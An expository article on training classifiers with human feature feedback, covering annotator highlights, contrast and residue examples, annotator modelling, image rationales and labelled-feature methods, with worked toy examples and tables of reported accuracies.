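# Training classifiers with human feedback about which input features matter

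## What labels leave open and what feature feedback adds

Feature feedback is any statement by a person about which parts or properties of an input matter, or do not matter, for its label. In ordinary supervised learning, people give a program inputs with the correct answers, such as that a film review is positive or that an X-ray shows pneumonia. With feature feedback they also give part of the reason, usually by highlighting words in a text, marking a region of an image, or naming a property that matters across the whole task. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) traces the idea back at least to 1990, and researchers have since studied learning with explanations in neural networks and large language models. People have mostly wanted feature feedback to help models learn from fewer labelled examples and to make them base their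 answers on evidence a person would accept. The second goal is hard to check, because a model can produce explanations that look like a person's and still compute its answers from something else.

### Classifiers, weights and losses

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses sentiment analysis as an example, where the input is a review and the classes are "positive" and "negative". The classifier uses features of the review, which are measurable properties such as whether a given word occurs in it. A linear classifier has a number, called a weight, for each feature. It multiplies each feature's value by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant (the bias) to get a score. A word like "awesome" should end up with a large positive weight and "abysmal" with a very negative one.

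Training sets the weights using labelled examples and a loss function, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the correct labels. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a classifier gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive. Its loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss, and the developers then measure accuracy on a test set that they kept out of training. A neural network is roughly many such classifiers stacked in layers, and it learns its own features during training.

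Most training adds a second quantity to the loss, a regularisation penalty, which depends on the weights themselves and not on the errors. The commonest one is the sum of the squared weights. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, lists penalties of this kind among the usual ways to narrow the choice when several quite different classifiers all reach high accuracy. The support vector machine, the classifier that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained on highlighted film reviews, puts the two together. It minimises

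½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of shortfalls)

where a review's shortfall is the amount by which its score misses +1 (for a positive review) or −1 (for a negative one), and C sets the price of missing.

### Two reviews and too many rules

Suppose a training set has two reviews and a vocabulary of four words. The positive review contains "excellent" and "subtitled", and the negative one contains "dreadful" and "sequel". A linear classifier with no bias scores them at exactly +1 and −1 if the weights of "excellent" and "subtitled" add up to 1 and those of "dreadful" and "sequel" add up to −1. These two equations have four unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels.

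| Rule | excellent | subtitled | dreadful | sequel | Sum of squares | Score of an "excellent sequel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Kind of film only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For any C of 0.5 or more, the support vector machine returns the third rule, because spreading the weight over two words halves the sum of squares. The penalty breaks the tie, but for a reason unrelated to what makes a review positive. The resulting classifier puts "excellent sequel" exactly on its decision boundary.

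More labels could settle the matter. If we add one review, "excellent sequel", labelled positive, the smallest weights that fit all three reviews are (1, 0, −1, 0), the sentiment rule. Labels can therefore carry this information, but only if the training data include a review that breaks the correlation between the words, and such reviews may be rare or missing. Ross quotes a parable about a father who points out sports cars from a motorway bridge until his son, sure that he has understood, shouts "that's a sports car!" at an old red Beetle. The boy would have got it right had he seen every car in the world, but a remark about colour would have taken less effort.

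*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same comparison with underdetermined equations to full-sized models. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In experiments on images, medical records and text, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed performed similarly on such held-out data but differently on tests of particular behaviours.

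### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in data that differ from it. "Subtitled" would be one if the good films in the training collection happened to be foreign. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the two classes: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout differed.

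The two results correspond to two kinds of accuracy. In-domain accuracy is measured on data drawn from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain accuracy is measured on data from elsewhere. Training does not directly control out-of-domain accuracy because it computes its loss only from in-domain examples, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out. If every excellent film in a collection is subtitled and every dreadful one is a sequel, all three rules in the table classify every held-out review correctly.

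Real classifiers behave much like the toy example. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a linear classifier to sentences from film reviews and inspected the largest weights. The top positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Among the negative words, "seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, had a larger weight than "failure". Such weights need not reduce accuracy on a random test sample, where the same associations hold, but they would on reviews of a bad Spielberg film. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report that text models trained in the standard way still often exploit such correlations and generalise worse as a result. Actors' names are among the shortcuts they study.

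Somebody has to decide which words are shortcuts, because correlation with the label isn't enough to identify them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts "Titanic", which is correlated with positive reviews but doesn't make a review positive, with "not", which a human reader also needs to get the sentiment right. People seem to find this judgement easy for single words. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of the terms, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

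Feature feedback can lower in-domain accuracy even when it works, which complicates the interpretation of nearly every experiment on it. In the two-review example, both rules fit the labels equally well, so moving to the sentiment rule does not lower in-domain accuracy. Sometimes, though, the shortcut helps predict the labels. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate in-domain classifier has to use the ink. If a person tells that model to ignore the ink and the instruction works, in-domain accuracy should fall. D'Amour and colleagues think that in many failures the better rules fit the labels as well as the shortcut does, and they expect that steering a model toward those rules need not lower in-domain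 accuracy.

### What a person can say about a feature

The simplest statement an annotator can make about a feature is that it matters. In a highlight, or rationale, the annotator does this by marking the part of the input that supports the label. A mask records the marks as a list of ones and zeros, so highlighting "excellent" in the two-word positive review gives (1, 0). If the highlight means only that "excellent" matters, it excludes the rule based on the kind of film, which gives "excellent" no weight, but not the smallest-weights rule, which gives it a weight of 0.5. To exclude that rule too, a training method has to treat the missing mark on "subtitled" as a statement that the word doesn't matter. This is risky. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they did not need to mark everything, so an unmarked word in their data may be irrelevant, or it may be a relevant word that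 the annotator skipped.

Feedback that a feature does not matter is stronger. If a person declares "subtitled" and "sequel" irrelevant and training sets their weights to zero, the sentiment rule is the only one left that scores the two reviews at +1 and −1. Ross uses masks in which a one marks a feature that should not affect the output, and he applies them as a soft penalty because the marks may be imprecise. But someone must know what to exclude. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that first show users which features the model is using, so that users only have to object to those that should not matter.

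A comparison, such as "this matters more than that", lies in between. Requiring "excellent" to have a larger weight than "subtitled" eliminates two of the three rules in the table, but it still allows weights of 0.51 and 0.49. People readily make such comparisons. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) describes participants who ranked features, adjusted their weights and reasoned about how they related. Earlier methods for text usually accepted only a yes or no for each keyword.

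Bar Oz and colleagues analyse feedback that compares two inputs. For example, a program calls a horse a zebra and shows an earlier picture of a zebra as its justification, and the teacher replies that the new animal has no stripes. Similarly, if a program labels the review of the excellent sequel negative because the review of the dreadful sequel was negative, the teacher can point to the word "excellent", which the new review contains and the old one lacks.

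These statements also differ in scope. A highlight applies to one input, whereas users of EluciDebug, an email sorter that Teso and colleagues discuss, gave feedback that applied to every message. They could raise the importance of words that the system was ignoring and lower that of words it was wrongly using. The difference hardly matters in a linear classifier over four words, because "excellent" has the same weight in every review. It matters when a word's effect depends on its neighbours. For example, "not" is important in "not excellent" but unimportant in "whether or not you saw the first film". Ross gives this as a reason for feedback on individual inputs, since a single list for the whole task treats each feature as important everywhere or nowhere.

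Highlights of any scope can only mark what is in the input. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give the example of a sentence about a blond child followed by the claim that the child has brown hair. An annotator can highlight "blond" and "brown", but needs a written sentence to explain that hair of one colour is not also the other.

### Explanations and what the output depends on

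Under the smallest-weights rule, deleting "subtitled" from the positive review lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. This drop measures the model's reliance on the word, which is how much the output changes when that feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

An attribution is a score for one input feature, computed from the model, that estimates how much that feature influenced the output. For a linear rule, it is the feature's weight times its value, here 0.5 for each word, and it matches the deletion test exactly. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on its context, so attributions are estimates, which researchers compute from gradients or by other methods.

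Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for strictly separating two standards for such explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how closely it agrees with the one a person would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the output depends on. Suppose a person would point to "excellent" alone. If the classifier uses the rule based on the kind of film, an explanation that points to "excellent" is perfectly plausible but entirely unfaithful. Pointing to "subtitled" would be faithful and, though implausible, much more useful because it reveals the shortcut. The same explanation meets both standards only for the sentiment rule.

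Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These explanations would help users make better decisions even though they have no connection to how the system works. Of the tests they survey, erasure is the closest to the deletion test above. An evaluator removes the words that an explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the output changes. They do not endorse its assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree but leave open how to measure it.

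Separating plausibility from faithfulness is especially important for feature feedback. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with human ones, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, and feature feedback uses human highlights for training. A model trained to reproduce them should score well on plausibility regardless of which input features its output depends on.

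### Two aims that need different tests

Zaidan and colleagues wanted to train classifiers with less data. Many features of a review could be responsible for its label, and it takes many examples to learn which ones are. An annotator's highlight gives a hint about which features matter. The right test is in-domain accuracy for a given number of labels or, better, for a given amount of annotators' time, since highlighting takes time too.

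Ross wanted a model to be "right for the right reasons", meaning that its implicit rules generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. An ordinary test set is nearly useless for checking this because, as the table shows, the best and worst rules have the same accuracy when the words always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that could separate these rules. The first compares accuracy across subgroups, as Wang and Culotta did by separately scoring sentences in which a shortcut word suggests the wrong label. The second uses test data from a different source, such as a site that reviews only sequels. The third edits single inputs. For example, changing "excellent, subtitled" to "excellent sequel" leaves the sentiment rule's score at 1 but lowers the smallest-weights rule's score from 1 to 0.

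Success at learning from fewer labels is weak evidence of success at removing shortcuts, and vice versa. Highlights could help a model find the right weight for "excellent" from a handful of reviews, and so raise in-domain accuracy, without changing the weight it gives "subtitled". They could also remove a shortcut such as surgical ink and lower in-domain accuracy. Hartmann and Sonntag's survey lists efficiency, out-of-domain performance and bias reduction as separate objectives. It has another column for work that uses human explanations to improve the model's own explanations. If that improvement is measured by agreement with human highlights, it does not show that the model needs fewer labels or is free of shortcuts.

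## Contrast examples built from highlighted text

Zaidan and colleagues turned highlights into a training signal by deleting the highlighted text. If an annotator marks "excellent" as a reason for calling a review positive, a copy of the review without that word, called a contrast example, should look less positive. The classifier may still label the copy positive, but should score it lower than the original.

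### The extra constraint

A support vector machine already has a target score for each review, so a second target is easy to add. Write w for the list of weights, x for the features of a review and y for its label, +1 or −1. The score is then w·x, and ordinary training has one constraint per review:

y × (w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here ξ is the review's shortfall, which is never negative and has the price C. If v is a contrast copy of the review, the new constraint is

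y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ × (1 − ξ′)

The number µ is the margin by which the original must outscore its copy. The shortfall ξ′ has its own price, so training now minimises

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of ξ) + C_contrast × (sum of ξ′)

Zaidan and colleagues advise setting C_contrast below C when the highlights are noisier than the labels.

Dividing the new constraint by µ gives it the same form as the old one:

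y × (w·(x − v)/µ) ≥ 1 − ξ′

The vector (x − v)/µ therefore works as an ordinary training example with the label y. Zaidan and colleagues call it a pseudo-example. It doesn't correspond to a real review, because it contains only the words deleted from the copy, with their values divided by µ. Existing software can train on a mixture of reviews and pseudo-examples if it accepts a different error penalty for each. The only complication is that the bias cancels in the subtraction, so the bias feature must be 0 in a pseudo-example instead of the usual 1.

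In a linear classifier, w·x − w·v is the combined weight of the deleted words, so the constraint sets a minimum for how much the model relies on the highlighted evidence.

### Solving the two-review example

Suppose an annotator highlights "excellent" in the positive review ("excellent", "subtitled") and "dreadful" in the negative one ("dreadful", "sequel"), and both penalties are high enough to rule out any shortfall. Deleting "excellent" leaves a copy containing only "subtitled", so the pseudo-example has 1/µ in the position for "excellent" and zeros elsewhere. With µ = 0.8, the constraint is 1.25 × (weight of "excellent") ≥ 1, so the weight must be at least 0.8. The positive review's label still requires the weights of "excellent" and "subtitled" to add up to at least 1. The weights that meet both conditions with the smallest sum of squares are 0.8 for "excellent" and 0.2 for "subtitled".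 By the same calculation, the negative review gives −0.8 for "dreadful" and −0.2 for "sequel".

| µ | excellent | subtitled | dreadful | sequel | Score of an "excellent sequel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The highlights make no difference when µ is 0.5 or less, because the smallest-weights rule already satisfies the constraint. When µ = 1, training returns the sentiment rule. The result also depends on C_contrast, the penalty for falling short of the margin. If µ = 1 but C_contrast is only 0.5, the trained rule falls somewhat short of the margin, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

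The weight on "subtitled" falls because "excellent" now contributes most or all of the score needed to fit the label, and the penalty on squared weights shrinks any weight that is no longer needed. The method doesn't mark "subtitled" as irrelevant, so if the training set also had a positive review whose only word was "subtitled", that word would still need a weight of 1, no matter what anyone highlighted in other reviews. This is a sensible way to treat incomplete highlights, since a relevant word that the annotator skipped can keep its weight, but so can a shortcut that helps to fit the labels.

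### Collecting highlights from annotators

Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One of the three researchers, who knew each review's correct label, highlighted 1,800 of them, averaging 8.55 highlights per review. Annotators were instructed to mark the most important words and phrases for or against seeing the film. They could skim plot summaries, and were warned that if they went back over a paragraph to find more highlights, they were probably doing too much.

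To measure how much work the annotation required, the team had two researchers and two paid students go through 150 reviews. They gave only the label for 50 reviews, only highlights for another 50 whose labels they already knew, and both for the last 50.

| Annotator | Highlights per review | Label only (minutes per kilobyte of text) | Label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
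| Student 2 | 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.5 |
| Researcher 1 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 11.4 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. The exception, Student 2, was by far the fastest at labelling, taking under half a minute per review. Zaidan and colleagues say the overhead is modest because anyone who labels a review has to read it and find some reasons anyway. All four annotators were faster when they did the labelling and highlighting together than separately.

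Annotators agreed fairly well by a lenient standard that counted any overlap between two highlights as agreement. Of Student 1's highlights, 91% matched someone else's, as did 76% of those from Researcher 2, who marked the most. Between pairs of annotators, agreement ranged from 40% to 80%. But in four cases, one researcher highlighted a passage as support for a positive label and the other highlighted part of it as support for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

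Later evidence on how long highlighting takes is more encouraging, though it comes from an easier task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and had some of them paste in two or three supporting sentences. Workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, but only about 8% of workers did that many. Single judgements from workers who gave excerpts also matched the official relevance ratings more often, 80% of the time against 65% for workers who gave none. Kutlu and colleagues suspect that the 2007 annotators took longer partly because they had many more passages to mark. Even so, their result suggests that highlights can be worth collecting even before any training method uses them.

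### Accuracy on film reviews

With 1,600 training reviews, an ordinary support vector machine classified 88.5% of the 200 test reviews correctly, and the version with contrast examples classified 92.2% correctly, about a third fewer errors. The features recorded which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in each review. Each figure is an average over nine overlapping training sets. The difference is statistically significant, but 3.7 points is only about seven test reviews. The test reviews came from the same archive as the training reviews, so the figures measure in-domain accuracy. The method was later tested on text from other sources.

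Most of the gain needed only half of the highlights:

| Training reviews | No highlights | Half the reviews highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random share of the highlights in every review, and the results were about the same. They suspect a real lazy annotator would do better than the simulated one, because a real one would mark the most noticeable phrases first.

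If highlighting doubles the time per review, labelling 800 reviews and highlighting half of them takes as long as labelling 1,200. This gave 89.2% accuracy, 0.7 points more than 1,600 plain labels gave. That difference amounts to one or two test reviews, so it is at most weak evidence that highlighting saves time. For someone like Student 2, whose time went up by a factor of 4.5, the same work takes as long as 2,200 plain labels, and the comparison no longer favours highlighting. The case is stronger for highlighting a collection that already has labels. At 1,600 reviews, accuracy from labels alone was levelling off, while highlights still added several points.

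Three further experiments, all with ordinary support vector machines, separated the highlights from the rest of the text. When the team deleted every highlight from the training reviews, accuracy on intact test reviews fell well below the baseline. They conclude that the highlights often covered most of the usable evidence. Accuracy may also have fallen because most of these reviews mix praise with criticism. A positive review stripped of its praise still contains its complaints, so the classifier learns to associate those complaints with the positive label.

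Training on the highlights alone did even worse. The unmarked text must contain useful evidence too, some of it too subtle or too scattered for an annotator to mark. The drop may again have a second cause, because the classifier was trained on a few short phrases but tested on full-length reviews. Treating each highlight as a separate training example helped somewhat, but accuracy stayed significantly below the baseline. The contrast method avoids both losses because it keeps the whole review and adds information about which parts matter most.

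### Highlights without a human annotator

Contrast examples might help because of what people chose to highlight, or just because they add constraints. *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification* (Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie, 2010) was meant to save annotators work, but its experiments also bear on this question. They used the same training method and film reviews but replaced the human highlights with automatic ones.

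One set came from OpinionFinder, a program that picks out words expressing positive or negative opinions. The researchers extended each such word to its whole sentence and kept the sentence only if most of its opinion words agreed with the review's label. For the second set, they did the same with a list of about 8,000 words with known positive, negative or neutral meaning. For the third, they randomly picked a quarter of the sentences in each review, about the share that contained a human highlight. They used this third set for a random-highlight control, a training run identical to the others except that the marks are meaningless. They also tried the automatic methods on four sets of product reviews, which had no human highlights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

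| Source of highlights | Films | Books | DVDs | Videos | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 | 80.20 | 80.95 | 82.40 | 87.40 |
| Human | 91.61 | – | – | – | – |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78 | 81.65 | 82.35 | 84.00 | 88.40 |
| Word list | 91.39 | 82.75 | 82.85 | 84.55 | 87.90 |
| Random sentences | 90.00 | 82.05 | 82.10 | 84.15 | 88.00 |

On film reviews, OpinionFinder did as well as the human annotator, even though the sentences it selected overlapped only moderately with the human highlights. Combining the two sources raised accuracy to 92.5%. OpinionFinder also depends on human knowledge about features, because it uses a list of positive and negative words that somebody compiled earlier for another purpose, and few tasks have such a list.

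The results for random sentences are more troubling for the method. Random sentences produced nearly half of the gain from human highlights on film reviews, and on product reviews they did about as well as the more careful selections. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that almost any sentence in a product review is a good highlight, because these reviews are short and mostly opinion. That explanation fits film reviews less well, because they average 31 sentences and only about a quarter of those express opinions. Part of the benefit there may come from the constraints themselves. A constraint on a random sentence requires only that the sentence count towards the review's label, and enough of these constraints could stop the classifier from depending too heavily on a few words. Human highlights gain three points over no highlights, but on this evidence only about 1.6 of those points come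 from the human choice of phrases.

### Keeping only the highlight

Deletion tests whether the highlighted words matter. Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, added the opposite operation, which keeps a highlight and removes everything else. They call the result a residue example. Their reasoning was that annotators who need not mark everything will leave some evidence unmarked, so the full text should also outscore a highlight on its own. With r for the residue example, the constraint is

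w·x − w·r ≥ µ × (1 − ξ″)

The difference on the left is the combined weight of the words outside the highlight. A contrast constraint therefore sets a minimum combined weight for the highlighted words, and a residue constraint sets one for the other words.

This is the wrong thing to do in the two-review example. If we apply only residue constraints to both reviews, with µ = 0.8, "subtitled" gets a weight of 0.8 and "excellent" only 0.2, and the "excellent sequel" scores −0.6. Residue examples make sense if the annotator missed evidence in the unmarked text, but they also strengthen any shortcut that text contains.

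Abedin and colleagues tested both kinds of example on aviation safety incident reports written by pilots, controllers and others. A classifier had to identify which of 14 causes, such as fatigue, weather or time pressure, contributed to each incident. The team highlighted 1,233 training reports and tested on 1,000 others. Precision is the percentage of the classifier's assigned causes that were correct, recall is the percentage of the true causes that it found, and the F-score combines the two.

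| Training | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| With contrast examples | 49.9 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| With residue examples | 36.9 | 72.8 | 49.0 |
| With both | 36.4 | 68.5 | 47.5 |

Contrast examples added only one point here. Residue examples doubled recall, but nearly two-thirds of the causes the classifier then assigned were wrong. A likely reason is that the team made residue examples only from reports that had the cause in question. Training on them would lead the classifier to treat the unmarked text as evidence for the cause, and because much of that text is ordinary flight narrative that also appears in other reports, the classifier would assign causes too readily.

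The improvement also depended on the setup. When Abedin and colleagues made each highlighted phrase a separate feature, the F-score rose to 45.8 without any extra examples, and adding residue examples left it at 45.8. They got their best score, 52.9, by combining these features with both kinds of example, allowing several highlights to be removed or kept at once, and including contrast examples made from reports without the cause.

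### Where deletion fails

Deleting a phrase does not always remove the evidence in it. The film review classifiers use only whether a word occurs, so if "excellent" appears twice and the annotator highlights it once, the original and the copy have the same value for that word. The difference is zero, so the highlight has no effect on the word's weight. This is useful for words like "the", which occur in many highlights but usually also elsewhere in the review.

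A highlight may also contain words that are not evidence, such as an actor's name, which is the kind of shortcut that highlights ought to remove. One sample highlight in the 2007 guidelines was a complaint that a film "makes watching Eddie Murphy a tedious experience". The contrast constraint applies to the combined weight of the deleted words, and the penalty on squared weights favours spreading that weight among them, so "eddie" and "murphy" could take a share of the negative weight along with "tedious".

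Other phrases lose their meaning when a classifier treats them as separate words. Yessenalina and colleagues discuss a favourable review that calls a film "just about impossible to hate". If an annotator highlights those words, the constraint pushes "impossible" and "hate" towards positive weights. The aviation classifiers had a similar problem with context, since an annotator may rightly highlight "busy" in a report of a distracted pilot, but a linear classifier gives the word the same weight in every report. Abedin and colleagues found that "busy" counted as evidence of preoccupation even in a report where the busy controller had nothing to do with the incident. Of the 62 false alarms they examined, 38 came from a relevant word that either referred to something that had not contributed to the incident or appeared in the wrong context.

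Some labels depend on the absence of evidence. People who write incident reports rarely list causes that played no part, so a report of an incident without fatigue has no passage for an annotator to highlight, and so no highlighted text to delete to make a contrast example.

Deleting words can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may cause problems for a classifier whose features depend on grammar. Zaidan and colleagues suggest replacing each deleted word with a placeholder that the classifier treats as an unknown word. They found no similar remedy for images. Suppose an annotator highlights the crossing point in a handwritten 8 because it distinguishes the digit from a 0. Painting those pixels white or black creates new shapes, and the classifier may respond to them. Ignoring every feature that depends on those pixels would discard too much, including features of the whole image.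 The problem is smaller for text because most words are missing from most reviews, which makes absence a natural default that pixels usually lack.

### Modelling the annotator

Partly for this reason, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, dropped deletion altogether. They treated the highlights as data to explain: given a classifier's weights, how likely is it that an annotator would have marked these particular words? Training looks for weights that explain both the labels and the highlights, by maximising the product over all reviews of

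p(label | review, θ) × p(highlights | review, label, θ, φ)

together with a penalty on large weights. Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the habits of the annotator. The first factor is an ordinary probabilistic classifier. The second goes through the review word by word and gives the probability that each word is inside or outside a highlight.

The second factor depends partly on how strongly a word supports the label according to θ. In a positive review, for example, a weight of 0.13 on "succeeds" made the odds of highlighting it about seven times those for a word with zero weight. The factor also depends on the annotator's style, such as how long the highlights tend to be and whether they end at punctuation. Style helps to account for irrelevant words, which an annotator may include only to complete a phrase. After training, only the first factor is needed to classify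 new reviews.

Zaidan and Eisner deliberately prevented the second factor from learning directly that annotators often highlight "great". Such a rule would have predicted the highlights better, but it would have explained them without changing the classifier. Under the restriction, the model can account for the frequent highlighting of "great" only by raising the word's weight in θ. They also had to reduce the influence of the highlights, because a hundred reviews have a hundred labels but about 74,000 words, each inside or outside a highlight. Without this reduction, the model predicted highlights better, but its classification accuracy was noticeably lower. The final version scaled the highlight term down to between 1/50 and 1/300 of its original size.

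The new method, modelling the annotator, beat contrast examples at every training size, though the difference was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews. Zaidan and Eisner also compared the two methods on 100 reviews, using highlights from each of four annotators in turn. Modelling the annotator improved on its own baseline by 5, 3, 6 and 4 points, while contrast examples improved on theirs by 3, 1, 2 and 2 points. Learning φ from the same annotator whose highlights were used to train the classifier usually worked best. A very simple description of the annotator's style gave almost all of the gain. The full version, with 115 features, predicted highlights significantly better than the simple one but classified reviews hardly any better.

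### Regions and attributes of images

In *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition* (2011), Donahue and Grauman kept the contrast constraint and changed what they deleted. Their classifier represented an image as a collection of small local patterns, each with a position, and counted how often each of 500 types of pattern occurred. An annotator outlined the region that had most influenced the label. To make the contrast example, the program counted only the patterns outside the outline. It did not repaint any pixels, so it created no new shapes. This method works only if each feature belongs to a particular place in the image.

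In a test with 15 types of scene, such as kitchens, coasts and offices, the method beat the best alternative for 13, though often by tiny amounts. Compared with training without highlights, it raised average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks the right images first, from 0.120 to 0.140 for kitchens but only from 0.1051 to 0.1052 for offices. Training on the highlighted regions alone was usually worse than training on the whole image with contrast examples, as it had been for text.

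A second test used photographs from a website where visitors rated each other's attractiveness. The classifier had to separate photographs in the top quarter of ratings from those in the bottom quarter, so guessing would give 50%. With 100 photographs of men per class, highlights by one of the researchers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 60.0%. With highlights from online workers, it stayed at 54.9%. Donahue and Grauman saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of highlights. They think one person's taste may be more consistent, and so easier to learn, than the tastes of 104 people. For photographs of women, the gains were about one percentage point or less.

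Donahue and Grauman also let annotators name attributes that cannot be outlined in an image, such as "smiling" or "youth". They described each photograph by the scores of classifiers that detect such attributes, and made a contrast example by lowering the scores of the attributes the annotator had named. With 15 photographs of public figures per class, attributes chosen separately for each photograph raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.4% for men but did not help for women. A single list of attributes for the whole task took almost no effort to collect and raised accuracy from 64.6% to 68.1% for men and from 51.7% to 55.7% for women.

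## Feedback about features across the whole task, and what can be proved

Feedback that covers a whole task, like Donahue and Grauman's single lists of attributes, takes little effort to collect for text too. A person who says that "puck" is a sign of hockey gives information about every message that contains the word, including unlabelled ones. Such simple feedback is also easier to analyse mathematically than highlights, and researchers have proved how much it can help if the person giving it meets certain conditions.

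### Asking about words as well as documents

*Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) added questions about words to active learning, in which the program chooses the examples that a person labels. In each round, the program picks a document near its current decision boundary for the person to label. It then shows ten words or short phrases that look informative so far, and the person ticks those that would help distinguish the categories. The program multiplies the value of each ticked word or phrase by 10 in all documents and retrains a support vector machine.

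The multiplication matters because of the penalty on squared weights. In the two-review example, ticking "excellent" raises its value from 1 to 10, so a weight of 0.1 now adds as much to the score as a weight of 1 did before, with a hundredth of the penalty. The smallest weights that give the positive review a score of 1 are then about 0.099 for "excellent" and 0.0099 for "subtitled", which contribute 0.99 and 0.01 to the score. If the person also ticks "dreadful", an "excellent sequel" scores 0.98, almost the same as under the sentiment rule. The classifier can still use unticked words, in case the person missed a relevant one.

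To test whether people can answer such questions, the team chose five tasks it thought a non-expert would understand and recruited eight participants, mostly computer science students. Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. The team used the fully labelled collection to compute the 20 most informative words. Participants ticked 65% of these, and 58% of the words they ticked were among the 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored only 38% and 35% on the same two measures.

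The team then replayed the participants' ticks in simulated training runs. The table gives F-scores in per cent.

| Task | 7 documents, labels only | 7 documents, with ticked words | 22 documents, labels only | 22 documents, with ticked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 49 | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 35 | 60 | 71 | 73 |
| Company earnings | 61 | 73 | 80 | 86 |
| Middle East politics | 14 | 29 | 32 | 49 |
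| Hurricane Mitch | 4 | 60 | 8 | 58 |

The gain is largest for Hurricane Mitch, where a person knows at once which word matters. News stories about different hurricanes share words such as "storm" and "damage", so a program needs many labels to learn to look for "Mitch". For cars and motorcycles, most of the gain is gone by 22 documents.

### Labelled words without labelled documents

Druck, Mann and McCallum, in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), did without labelled documents altogether. Their annotators assign words to classes, such as "puck" to hockey, and the program trains on these labelled features and a pile of unlabelled documents. A generalized expectation criterion is a term in the training objective that scores the model's average prediction over a set of inputs. Here the set is all the unlabelled documents that contain a given word,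 and training minimises

sum over labelled words of D(stated proportions ‖ predicted proportions) + ½ × (sum of squared weights)

The stated proportions say how often documents with the word should belong to each class. The predicted proportions are the model's class probabilities, averaged over those documents. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and otherwise positive:

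D(p ‖ q) = sum over classes of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose four unlabelled messages contain "puck" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 of being about hockey. The average is 0.65. If the stated proportion is 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.35), or about 0.17. Training reduces this divergence by raising the messages' hockey probabilities. The divergence depends only on the average, so a baseball message that mentions a puck can still be classified correctly.

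The program assigns 90% to the class the annotator chose and divides the rest among the others. Druck and colleagues did not ask annotators for the proportions because they doubted that people could estimate them.

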